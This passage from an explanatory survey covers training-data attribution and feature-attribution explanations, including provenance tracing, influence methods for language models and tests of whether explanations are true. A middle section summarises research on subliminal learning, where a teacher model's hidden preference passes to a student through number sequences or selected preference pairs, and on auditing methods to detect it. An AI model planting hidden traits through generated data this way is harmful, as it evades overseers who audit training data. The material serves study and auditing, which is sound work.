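These experiments are good evidence that the scores help people find bad labels, but weak evidence about why the real model gave one person a particular output, because the scores are based on a nearest-neighbour stand-in and a measure of overall performance. The choice of measure also affects which records look harmful. Corrections chosen to raise accuracy sometimes made the model less fair between men and women. When fairness was the target, recomputing the scores after every correction often helped.

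### Describing the responsible records

A list of 400 record numbers explains little, so some systems search for a readable condition that selects the records, or start from a complaint that a person can put into words.

Rain, a system from 2020, traces complaints about totals to training records. For example, a manager might count the predicted defaults in each district and complain that one district's count is too high, without needing to know which individual predictions are wrong. Rain uses influence functions and the provenance of the total to search for the training records whose removal would do most to resolve the complaint.

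Gopher (2022) starts from a measure of bias. It searches for conditions such as "under 25 and renting" and estimates how much less biased the model would be without the training records that meet them. A developer can discuss such a condition with someone who knows how the lender collected the data. But records that meet the same condition can come from different sources, and a faulty import may have affected records that share only a source file. If provenance is stored in extra columns, such as source file or branch, the same kind of search could also find records that share a source.

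*CausalExplain* (Ashkari and Rezig, 2025) demonstrates a system that explains single predictions from any model. It also describes subsets of the training data by conditions on their values, but it uses a causal diagram to find the subsets that drive a prediction. Its explanations therefore depend on the diagram being correct.

Another approach is to have the model identify a training record along with each prediction. In *Provenance Networks*, Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2025) train a network with two branches, one that classifies an image and one that learns to recognise each training image by its number. For a new image, the second branch outputs the number of the most likely training image.

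This method is quick, and its results are easy to inspect. But the branch learns to recognise images, so for a new image it mostly selects training images that look similar, which may not be the ones that influenced the classification. If the training set contains ten nearly identical pictures of a shoe, the network may select one of them even though removing it would change nothing, because nine others remain. The selection also comes from a different branch than the classification it is supposed to explain, though the two branches share some layers.

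### From a Titanic passenger back to the source table

A complete explanation would start from an output, find the training records that influenced it, and follow each of those back to its source. Missier and colleagues demonstrated this chain in 2025 with the Titanic data. In their notation, I(h(x)) is the set of training records that influenced the model's output for x, and the explanation is the provenance of each of them:

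XEE(x) = { prov(d) : d ∈ I(h(x)) }

They prepared the data with a short script, trained a small neural network to predict who survived, and picked passenger 436 from the test set, Lucile Carter, a 14-year-old in first class who survived. TracIn ranked passengers 234, 775 and 262 as the most influential, all of whom also survived. They then used PROLIT to trace the record of passenger 234, Lillian Asplund, back to the step that filled in her age with the median. The paper's figure gives the filled-in age as 5.

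That number can't be the median, because half of the passengers with a known age would then have to be five or younger. In the commonly used version of the dataset, the median is 28 and Lillian Asplund's age isn't missing. It is recorded as 5, her age when the ship sank. Perhaps someone removed her age to illustrate the method and then drew the figure with the original value. The example still shows that a person can trace an output back to a preparation step, but it isn't evidence that a filled-in age influenced this prediction.

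In the source table, passengers 234 and 262 have the same surname and ticket number, so two of the three most influential records belong to one family, which the paper doesn't discuss. The script deletes names and tickets before training, so the training table no longer shows this link, but the provenance record leads back to the source rows that do. If the two records support the prediction together, removing only one could understate the family's influence.

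Missier and colleagues did not examine why these three records rank so high, and only suggest that the passengers may be similar to number 436 in age or sex. They also left open whether other influence methods would identify the same records, and they point out that the methods involve randomness. They leave these questions to future research, along with whether the approach works for large datasets and complex models and whether it helps the people who receive the explanations.

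The most important gap would be easy to close because the model is so small. Someone could retrain the network without passenger 234, without 262 and without both, keeping the random choices fixed, and see how the prediction for passenger 436 changes. Testing the step that fills in missing ages would instead require changing the rule for every passenger with no known age and then retraining, because the script gave them all the same median.

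## Tracing a language model's output to its training text

The Titanic network is small enough to retrain with one passenger left out of the data, but even one full training run of a large language model is very expensive. It is also harder to test changes to the input. A loan applicant's income is always in the same column, so a lender can change it and see what the model does, whereas a prompt is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the same word can be decisive in one sentence and irrelevant in another. The model also produces its answer one token at a time, adding each token to the input for the next. Researchers often explain the probability of one particular answer, such as "Dutch" after a question about someone's native language, because this gives them a single number to work with.

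Language models also learn in several stages. Pre-training on general text comes first, and post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions, comes last. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, give figures for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, one of the few large models with fully open training data:

| Stage | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 3.08 billion | 4,575 billion |
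| Mid-training | 81 million | 34 billion |
| Post-training | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion |

Post-training accounts for only 0.03% of the tokens but shapes how the model answers. Many companies keep their training text secret, so outsiders can't trace an output to it.

### Matching, supporting and causing

Suppose a model writes that Seattle built the Space Needle for the 1962 World's Fair. Someone who wants to trace this sentence could look for training text that:

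- *matches* it, because it contains the same words
- *supports* it, because the statement follows from the text
- *caused* it, because the model would have written something else without the text

A language model might write that the Space Needle was built for Seattle's 1962 World's Fair. A travel guide that describes the tower as the centrepiece of the fair supports this sentence in different words, while a forum post might quote the sentence in order to deny it. Removing either text from the training data would probably not change the output, since many other pages state the same fact. A text can also affect an answer without mentioning the answer's subject.

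Researchers sometimes confuse the texts that cause a language model to produce a fact with the texts that express it. *TRAK* (2023) defines fact tracing as finding the training examples that *cause* the model to produce a fact. But in the benchmark it uses, methods are scored on finding texts that *express* the fact, which an ordinary search engine can do without access to the model.

### Searching for exact matches

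OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of a model's response that occur word for word in the training data. Reading through 4.6 trillion tokens for every response would take far too long, so the system sorts all positions in the corpus in advance by the text that follows them, like entries in a dictionary. To find the longest match starting at a given word of the response, it looks up where the text from that word onward would fall in this order. One of the two neighbouring entries must begin with the longest match, so a single lookup is enough.

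Many of the matches are trivial, because phrases like "on the other hand" are common. OLMoTrace multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain rare words. For a response of 458 tokens, the average in the paper's speed test, it keeps at most 23 stretches. It then fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, which takes about 4.5 seconds in total. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight.

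The documents are often only loosely related to the response. On a relevance scale from 0 to 3, the language model GPT-4o gave the first document an average of 1.82 and the first five an average of 1.50. (Its ratings of an earlier version had a rank correlation of 0.73 with a human expert's.)

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of the model's output or as evidence for it. In one of their examples, the model solved a problem from a mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace found one step, the calculation 10!/(4!(10 − 4)!) = 210, in the post-training data. The match doesn't show whether the model memorised this line or learned the formula from other exercises and worked out the answer.

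Exact matching is better suited to checking whether a phrase is original, but it can miss text that has been slightly changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens, but much worse than a method called HST on passages longer than 15 tokens, because each renamed variable interrupts the match.

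### How often influential text states the fact

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared searching for support with searching for influence. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of web text with 160 billion tokens. For each of 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located, they ranked all 365 million passages in the corpus with three methods. The methods included BM25 and Gecko, which compares texts by meaning.

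The third was TrackStar, their own method, which is related to influence functions and designed for large scale. It calculates a gradient for every passage and for the question with its answer, and compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers. A passage gets a high score if its gradient points in nearly the same direction as the question's. The score doesn't depend on the length of the gradients, because otherwise long, irrelevant passages would rank highest. TrackStar also gives less weight to the parts of the gradient that all the questions share, such as those from the template's wording. The compressed gradients for C4 take up 87 terabytes.

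Retraining the model without the passages was infeasible, so the researchers instead trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The last column gives the average increase over the top ten passages for each fact.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability |
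|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

The search methods were much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had at least 2.5 times as much effect on the model. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences known to state the fact had less effect (+0.52%) than the ones TrackStar picked (+0.90%).

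For facts that occur 100 to 1,000 times in the corpus, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% shared at least part of a name with it. When the model's answer was marked wrong, only 7.1% of the top passages stated that answer, and many of those answers were right. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, but the dataset listed "comedian". These percentages are approximate because another language model classified the passages. In a manual check, 13% of the passages it had accepted didn't state the fact, and 11% of those it had rejected did.

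The other influential passages suggest how the model guesses. It correctly answered that a man called Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the most influential passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model had probably learned to associate the first name with Ethiopia. Some results are noise, such as a podcast about comics that ranked first for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit.

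One extra training step on a passage shows the effect of seeing it again, which can be very different from the effect of never having seen it. If thousands of pages imply that Munich is in Germany, the model learns this early, so one more page hardly changes the model. Each page has little measured influence, although removing all of them could change the answer. Chang and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why the share of passages stating the fact drops again for the most common facts.

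TrackStar ranked supporting passages higher as models got larger and trained for longer. This suggests that more capable models learn facts more from text that states them, though even in the largest model tested, the most influential passages were not always the ones that stated the fact.

### Later tests of influence

Later studies differ on whether search or gradient methods work better. In *DATE-LM* (2025), gradient methods did better than BM25 even at finding supporting passages. The paper explains the opposite result in earlier tests by the heavy word overlap between their questions and passages. In its retraining experiments, removing the passages picked by attribution methods changed the model's factual answers the most. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) calls the published conclusions conflicting and introduces a benchmark that changes one property of the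 corpus at a time.

A method's score also depends on how many candidates it has to search. When Chang and colleagues ran TRAK on 300 candidate sentences per fact, it scored 0.401 on a scale where 1 means the first result always states the fact. With 19.6 million candidates, it scored 0.001. A good result on a small set of candidates is therefore little reason to trust a method on a whole corpus.

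Checks by retraining remain rare because they take so much compute. The one in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning on a small dataset takes much less compute to study. *Small edits, large models* (2026) applies TrackStar and MAGIC, which estimates the effect of removing a document, to 72 documents. The researchers ran MAGIC with five random orderings of the documents because a pilot experiment suggested that scores from a single ordering can be unreliable even when the method's own checks show no problem.

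### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a trait from training data that have nothing to do with it, an effect they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed their procedure with open models:

1. A teacher model gets an instruction such as "You love cats" and then continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
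2. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. A student, which is a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining sequences.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

Under the right conditions, the student usually names the teacher's animal. Its training data contain only numbers, so nothing in them matches or supports this answer. Looking inside the model doesn't help much either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found no sign of the animal in a model's activations as it processed such data. It also cites earlier work in which models that read hundreds or thousands of the sequences couldn't name the animal.

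The signal seems to lie partly in how often the teacher produces each number. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn with the same frequencies, so that each number was unrelated to its neighbours. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models, so the order or context of the numbers must matter as well.

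Provenance can record a cause that doesn't appear in the training text. A PROV record would link the numbers to the teacher run that generated them, and that run to the instruction to love cats. An auditor could then retrain the student without that batch and compare its answers with the original student's.

The record also has to include how the data were selected. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a related effect in which the biased model writes none of the training data. Each pair in an existing dataset has a preferred and a rejected answer, and the model scores the pair by how much an instruction to love owls strengthens its own preference for the preferred answer. A student model trained on the highest-scoring pairs starts to favour owls. A record of who wrote each answer would not reveal the cause, because the bias comes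 from how the pairs were selected.

### When the effect appears and vanishes

Many of these experiments use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and learns an addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is called the *rank*, and the constant α scales the addition. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 1 adjusts 8,000.

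Nief and colleagues found that the preference transferred best at medium LoRA ranks and not at all with full fine-tuning, and concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues showed that the weak results at low ranks came from using the same learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, rank 1 transferred the preference best and the effect declined steadily as the rank rose.

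The amount of data explains most of the remaining variation. With 25,800 number sequences, the student named cats 87% of the time at rank 1 but only 3% of the time with full fine-tuning. With 500,000 sequences, the preference transferred strongly at every rank tested and with full fine-tuning. At the higher ranks, repeating 10,000 sequences 40 times did not work as well as using new ones. Penalties that keep the student close to the original model made the effect stronger, so they did not work as a defence. These results use the learning rate that produced the strongest preference in each setting, so they show what can happen rather than what usually does.

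Changing the prompt can also make the effect disappear. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about its favourite animal. It did so in only 0.9% of answers when tested with the default prompt of Qwen, the model it was based on. An auditor who used only the default prompt would have concluded that the data were harmless.

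Transfer also depends on how the teacher gets its preference. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) found that instructing the teacher transferred the preference for only one of four models. Adding a trained vector to the teacher's internal activations instead transferred it for all four, including with full fine-tuning. A later replication with an image-and-text model, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), used 100,000 number sequences and found nearly as strong an effect on the student's answers at rank 256 as at rank 8.

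Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. Tang and colleagues tested this by training students with many settings and comparing them with control students, whose teachers had no added preference. The last column covers only the runs that beat every control.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in the animal's probability |
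|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can occur between models that don't share a starting point, but it is much weaker. Judging the risk from model-written data therefore requires knowing which model wrote the data, which model will train on it, and how.

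### Finding the responsible numbers

Training-data attribution doesn't depend on what a text is about, so it might succeed where reading the data fails. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried it on three models with three animals each. They scored the training data with several gradient methods and trained new student models on the high- or low-scoring data.

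EK-FAC, a form of influence function, worked best. For a preference for dogs in one Qwen model, training on only the top-ranked 10% of tokens had the same effect as training on all of them. The ranking was much less reliable for elephants. Scores for whole sequences had almost no effect on an OLMo model, except for dogs. The researchers found no consistent explanation for these differences.

Another approach usually did better on single tokens. It looks for points in a sequence where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. But this requires access to those other teachers, which an outside auditor is unlikely to have. The gradient methods need a question whose answer they can explain, such as the one about favourite animals, so someone has to suspect the preference first.

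Morgulis and Hewitt found a way to look for a bias without knowing what it is. They froze the original model and trained a single vector to make the model reproduce the suspicious data. When they added this vector to the model's activations on neutral prompts, another language model could describe the bias from the answers. They showed that this works on data from teacher models that had a vector added to their activations. These teachers also transfer preferences more strongly than instructed teachers do.

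Experiments on a model's activations can explain how a prompt led to an output, but not which training data the behaviour came from. Nief and colleagues took a student model that had acquired a preference and copied activations from its early layers into the original model, which then showed the same preference. This shows that the copied activations are enough to produce the answer, but not whether the student learned the preference from numbers or from essays about cats.

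### What is on record about text corpora

Public records of training text are much less detailed than the provenance records for tables. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) audited 44 widely used collections containing 1,858 datasets for fine-tuning. With help from legal and AI experts, the project traced each dataset's source, licence and conditions of use, and published a search tool for the results. Developers can use the tool to avoid datasets with unsuitable licences. But the audit describes whole datasets rather than single passages, and it doesn't cover the far larger body of text used in pre-training.

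The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries. Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *Template for the public summary of training content*, lists the template as in force since 2 August 2025 with a grace period, and gives 2 August 2027 as the second date of entry into force. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) proposes a framework for judging the summaries, which are meant to help people exercise their rights over copyrighted work and personal data.

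A summary of the training data can help a writer find out whether a model might have trained on her work, but it can't show which text caused an answer. Even a complete list of files would not be enough to explain why the student model loved cats. A reader would think an entry such as "Number sequences, 25,800 examples" was harmless unless it also included the model that wrote the sequences and the instruction that model was following.

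## Testing whether an explanation is true

A reviewer can often test a causal explanation by changing the supposed cause and checking whether the output changes. Reading the explanation is not enough to tell whether it is true. The table lists the steps in the order a reviewer would normally take them.

| Step | What it can refute | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim as a prediction about an intervention | Nothing yet, but it exposes claims that no result could contradict | Some thought |
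| Change the input and rerun the model | Claims about what the model does with its inputs | Access to the model and usually a handful of runs |
| Change one pipeline step and rerun everything after it | Claims about the effect of that step | The raw data, the code and often a new training run |
| Retrain without the named records, with several random seeds | Claims that those records are responsible | Many training runs |
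| Add a feature known to be irrelevant | The belief that a high score means an informative feature | At least one training run |
| Report the spread | Claims based on differences that could be chance | Repeats of the runs above |

### From a claim to a prediction

Suppose a lender tells the refused applicant that her low income was the reason. This explanation can't be tested until someone adds what would have happened with a different income. One testable version is that the model would have approved her with an income of 3.5 and the same debt payment of 1. Rerunning the model gives 35 − 28.6 = 6.4, so this claim is true. The claim that an income of 3 would have been enough is false, because the score would still be −3.3.

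The prediction also has to include what else changes. A claim about a collected field such as income covers its effect through the debt ratio, so a reviewer who types an income of 4 into the model has to recompute the ratio too. If the reviewer leaves the ratio at 0.5, the score is 40 − 50 = −10, and income will seem not to have been the reason.

Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". Rerunning the model can answer only the first question.

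Watson argues that explanations must be "severely tested". A test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it. Raising the applicant's income to 100 is a weak test, since almost any lending model would then approve her. It is more informative to also test a change to something the explanation presents as unimportant. Her debt payment scored 0 when she was compared with an applicant who pays the same amount, yet lowering the payment to 0.4 raises her total to 20 − 20 = 0, which is enough for approval.

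### Rerunning the pipeline

Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested how changing one data preparation step affects explanations. They trained models to classify artificial images of 8 by 8 pixels by the four-block shapes they contained. Neighbouring background pixels were correlated, and whitening transforms the pixels to remove such correlations. They tried five forms of whitening or closely related techniques, retrained three kinds of model for each, and checked whether 16 explanation methods highlighted the shapes.

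Three of the variants made the explanations almost as accurate, on average, as those for images whose background pixels had never been correlated. The other two helped less, and the improvement differed between explanation methods. A reviewer who examined only one finished model could not have told how much its explanations depended on this step.

A full rerun combines a step's effect on training with its effect on the row we want to explain. Keeping the old model and changing only that row may not separate the two effects, because the changed row may be unlike anything in the training data. In the pneumonia data, for example, replacing a heart rate of 0 with a true pulse of 75 would show what the old model predicts in a range where its training data had no patients.

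### Retraining without the named records

Suppose a report attributes the refusal to 400 past loans from one branch. The reviewer trains the model five times on all the data and five times without those loans, using different random seeds. The scores below are invented.

| Training data | The applicant's score in five runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All records | −30, −27, −33, −29, −31 | −30 |
| Without the 400 loans | −28, −31, −26, −30, −30 | −29 |

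The averages differ by 1 point, while runs on identical data differ by up to 6. These results don't support the report's claim, and they make an effect as large as 10 points very unlikely. With only one run of each kind, the reviewer might have compared −33 with −26 and concluded that the loans mattered a lot. Removing 400 randomly chosen loans also helps, since losing that many records of any kind could change the score. The linear datamodelling score makes such comparisons for many random subsets, but it tests an attribution method rather than a claim about one branch.

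Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, describe a similar test for features, "Remove and Retrain", which compares models trained with and without the features that an explanation ranks highest. They object that people often need explanations for models they cannot access. Like LOCO, the test can also miss a feature that the original model used if the retrained model can use a near-copy instead.

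### A feature that should not matter

The easiest irrelevant feature to add is a column of random numbers. The reviewer retrains the model with this column and recomputes the importance scores. If the column gets a high score, either the model has learned noise or the method gives importance to features the model doesn't use. The reviewer can find out which by changing the column's values and checking whether the model's predictions change. Watson tested his own importance measure on simulated features with no true effect to see how often it wrongly called them important.

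A suppressor variable is a harder test. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives a minimal example in which a model must recover a signal s from two features, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where d is noise unrelated to s. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which equals s exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the features look equally important, although x₂ contains no information about s.

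Haufe and colleagues define a requirement for such cases, the *statistical association property*. A method has this property if every feature it gives a clearly non-zero score is statistically associated with the outcome. They list LIME, SHAP, permutation importance, partial dependence and counterfactual explanations among the methods that lack it. Whether Shapley values have the property may depend on the value function.

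A method can lack this property and still describe the model correctly. Changing only x₂ in the model's input does change its output, but in the world a change in d would change both features by the same amount and leave the output as it was. The test therefore shows that a feature's high score does not imply that the feature is informative about the outcome.

### Reporting the spread

When Patel grouped people's ages, LIME's ranking of the features changed less than it did between reruns with nothing changed. Without the reruns, a reader would have attributed the change to the grouping.

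*φ-Table* (2025) notes that summaries of a whole model usually rank features by their average absolute SHAP score over many cases, without showing direction, uncertainty or stability. A feature that scores +5 for half of the people and −5 for the rest then looks the same as one that scores +5 for everybody.

The report should also state which steps the reviewer repeated. Recomputing the scores for one trained model shows only the error from the explanation method's random sampling. The scores can be very stable across these repeats and still change completely when someone retrains the model with a new seed.

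### Why axioms are no substitute

Developers often justify a scoring method by the axioms it satisfies, which are general properties such as the four that uniquely determine Shapley values. *Completeness* usually means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as the average output. *Linearity* here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature must get the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

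Take the model f(x) = x, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. The average output is 0. With only one feature, completeness leaves no choice about the Shapley score, which at x = 0 is

φ = f(0) − E[f(X)] = 0 − 0 = 0

Raising x by 0.5 raises the output by 0.5, yet the score at this point is 0. The models f(x) = −x and f(x) = 0 also get a score of 0 here, although raising x lowers the output of the first and doesn't change the output of the second.

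The 0 correctly accounts for the difference from the average output, as it does for an applicant whose income is exactly average. It doesn't show what would happen if x changed, and satisfying more axioms wouldn't help. Haufe and colleagues consider such axioms meaningful sanity checks but point out that they don't define a correct explanation.

### The impossibility theorem

A score other than 0 can be just as uninformative. Suppose a model outputs x when x is between −0.5 and 0.5, and a constant c everywhere else. The middle range covers half of the cases and its outputs average 0, so the model's average output is c/2 and the score at x = 0 is −c/2. A second model that outputs −x in the middle range and c everywhere else has the same score. If c is −6, both models have a score of 3, but near x = 0 the first model's output rises with x and the second model's output falls.

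Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this for all methods that are complete and linear. These include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline input to the case. The theorem has two assumptions:

- The feature can vary around its current value, and the baseline data include values outside the range of changes we are asking about.
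- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the case with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks satisfy this, but linear models don't.

Now take any two claims about the model's behaviour near the case, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls", and any rule that chooses between them using only the scores. Let p be the lowest probability, over all the models that rise, that the rule correctly chooses "rises". Let q be the corresponding probability for models that fall. Then

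p + q ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves ½ + ½ = 1, so no such rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing. SHAP scores alone therefore can't reliably show whether an applicant should raise or lower a value, or whether a model responds to a watermark. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made this kind of inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

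SHAP satisfies both axioms, and the theorem shows that this doesn't make its scores informative about local behaviour. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem too broadly when they summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem also doesn't apply to the slope of the model at a point, because the slope isn't a complete method. For f(x) = x the slope is 1 everywhere, so it correctly shows the effect of a small change.

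Because a worst case may not be typical, Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset with different seeds and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They then checked how well the scores predicted whether the output was sensitive to the change and which way it moved. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all tests. Simpler methods based on local slopes sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

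Part of this result probably comes from the rule used to interpret the scores, under which a higher score was a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. This rule fails even in a linear model. If income has a positive weight, everyone with a below-average income gets a negative score for it, although a higher income would help them. A sensible reader who knows that the applicant's income is low would draw the right conclusion from the negative score. The theorem doesn't have this weakness, since it covers every way of reading the scores.

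### Why direct queries escape

Changing the input and rerunning the model avoids the theorem because the reviewer observes the behaviour instead of inferring it from a score. The task has to come first, since it determines which inputs to try. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes if there is a known limit L on how fast the output can change with the input. To find out whether the output changes by at least ε when a feature changes by up to δ, we try n random values in that range. The probability of detecting a real effect is

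1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so ten features that can all change together, such as the pixels of a watermark, need roughly 20,000 runs to exceed 90%. That may still be feasible for a small model. Decision trees have no such limit L because their outputs jump suddenly, but a reviewer with access to a tree can read off the thresholds where the jumps occur.

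### Images with known answers

Most real datasets have no known correct explanations, so some researchers construct data that do. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, generated 64 by 64 pixel images of T-shaped and L-shaped figures on noisy backgrounds. In the simplest task, a T in one corner means one class and an L in the opposite corner means the other. In the harder tasks, the figures multiply the background noise, vary in position and rotation, or determine the class only in combination. The correct explanation is the set of pixels that make up the figures, and one measure of an explanation is the share of total importance it assigns to those pixels.

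One study tested 16 explanation methods on three kinds of model and found no single best method. Most did worse when neighbouring background pixels were correlated, because a model can then use the background to remove noise from the figure. On two of the harder tasks with such backgrounds, a standard edge detector, which does not use the model, beat nearly all of the methods.

The benchmark counts a pixel as important only if it is related to the class. If a network uses background pixels, a method that highlights them describes the network correctly but loses points. A low score is therefore strong evidence against using a method to learn about the data, such as which tissue shows a disease, but weaker evidence against using it to debug the network.

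Gjølbye and colleagues try to fix the problem with PatternLocal. This method starts from a simple linear approximation of the model around the case, such as the one LIME produces, and replaces each feature's weight with a measure of how closely the feature varies with the approximation's output. In their example with x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, the output is s. The new score is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, because d is unrelated to s.

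In the reported tests, PatternLocal consistently beat the other methods on the XAI-TRIS images. PatternLocal needs representative training data with enough cases similar to the one it explains. The researchers tuned every method's settings on a separate part of the benchmark, and results may be worse on real data, which has no known answers to tune against. Haufe is an author of the PatternLocal paper and of both papers by Clark, so independent tests would be valuable.

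### When methods disagree

When the true explanation is unknown, many people compare several explanation methods and hope that they agree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared about whether the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. All but one thought that the sizes of the scores weren't comparable between methods.

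In the researchers' own comparison of scoring methods, disagreement varied widely between datasets. For news articles, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words at the same rank. For photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked regions of the image very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages slopes around the case, had a correlation of only 0.001 when they ranked single pixels.

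On the tables, the plain slope agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with the slope multiplied by the input, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The function f(x) = x shows why. At x = 0, the slope is 1, but the slope times the input is 0. Both can be right, because the slope describes the effect of a small change and the product describes the difference from an input of zero.

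In a second study, people who work with explanations saw pairs of conflicting ones and chose which to rely on. The paper gives the number of participants as both 24 and 25. In 86% of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. It would be better to choose the method that fits the question and then test its explanation on the model.

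Later work has looked for causes of the disagreement and ways to reduce it. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) uses simulated data to study how the choice of baseline and the display of scores can mislead readers. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This could help if it produces simpler models, but agreement that results from training couldn't count as evidence that the explanations are true. Methods can also agree because they share a mistake, as many do when they give importance to a suppressor.

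### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Two kinds of neural network correctly classified 99.5% and 100% of the XAI-TRIS images with moving figures and correlated backgrounds, but the explanations identified the figures much better for one network than for the other. Clark and colleagues warn that users may assume that models with similar accuracy have similar explanations.

How much it matters that equally good models can have different explanations depends on the question. The applicant doesn't need to know that another model would have refused her based on different features. But a hospital that wants to learn what predicts a disease should worry, because a score that changes between equally good models can't be a fact about the disease alone. The hospital could train several accurate models and report the range of scores for each feature. A feature that scores high in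 all of them is a better candidate for further study, though it could still be a suppressor.

### Scores as summaries and hypotheses

A feature score can be useful even if it fails as a causal claim. "Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem" treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model. If a developer can test each signal, a false one may waste only a few minutes.

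Other researchers hope to find scientific hypotheses this way, such as unknown combinations of genes that contribute to a disease. Haufe and colleagues reply that the highlighted features may be suppressors, so the methods can't reliably support discovery. This is a good objection to publishing the scores as findings, but a weaker one to using them to choose experiments. Suppose a laboratory can run 20 experiments, and it finds eight real effects by following the scores but would have found two by choosing at random. The scores are then useful even though most of the leads are false. But the laboratory needs evidence of such a hit rate. It should also check whether simple correlations would have done as well, since the edge detector's success shows that an elaborate method can lose to a very simple one.

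### What a causal explanation must report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for the assumptions behind feature scores. A causal explanation also has to include the question it answers, the pipeline it applies to and the tests it has passed. The last column shows what the lender could write for the refused applicant.

| Item | What to report | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Whether it concerns the model, its training or the world | Why did this model refuse this application? |
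| Comparison case | The case or average that the output is compared with | An approved applicant with an income of 4 and a debt payment of 1 |
| Value function | How the method fills in unknown values | With the comparison applicant's income or debt payment; the ratio is then recomputed |
| Causal assumptions | What affects what, and who says so | The lender's code computes the ratio from both fields; a change in income doesn't change the debt payment |
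| Pipeline version | The code, stored values and model behind the decision | The versions in use on the day of the refusal |
| Tests passed | Each prediction, its result and the spread; also the tests nobody ran | Refused at an income of 3.1 and approved at 3.2, with no random variation; nobody retrained the model |

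## Writing the explanation for the person who receives it

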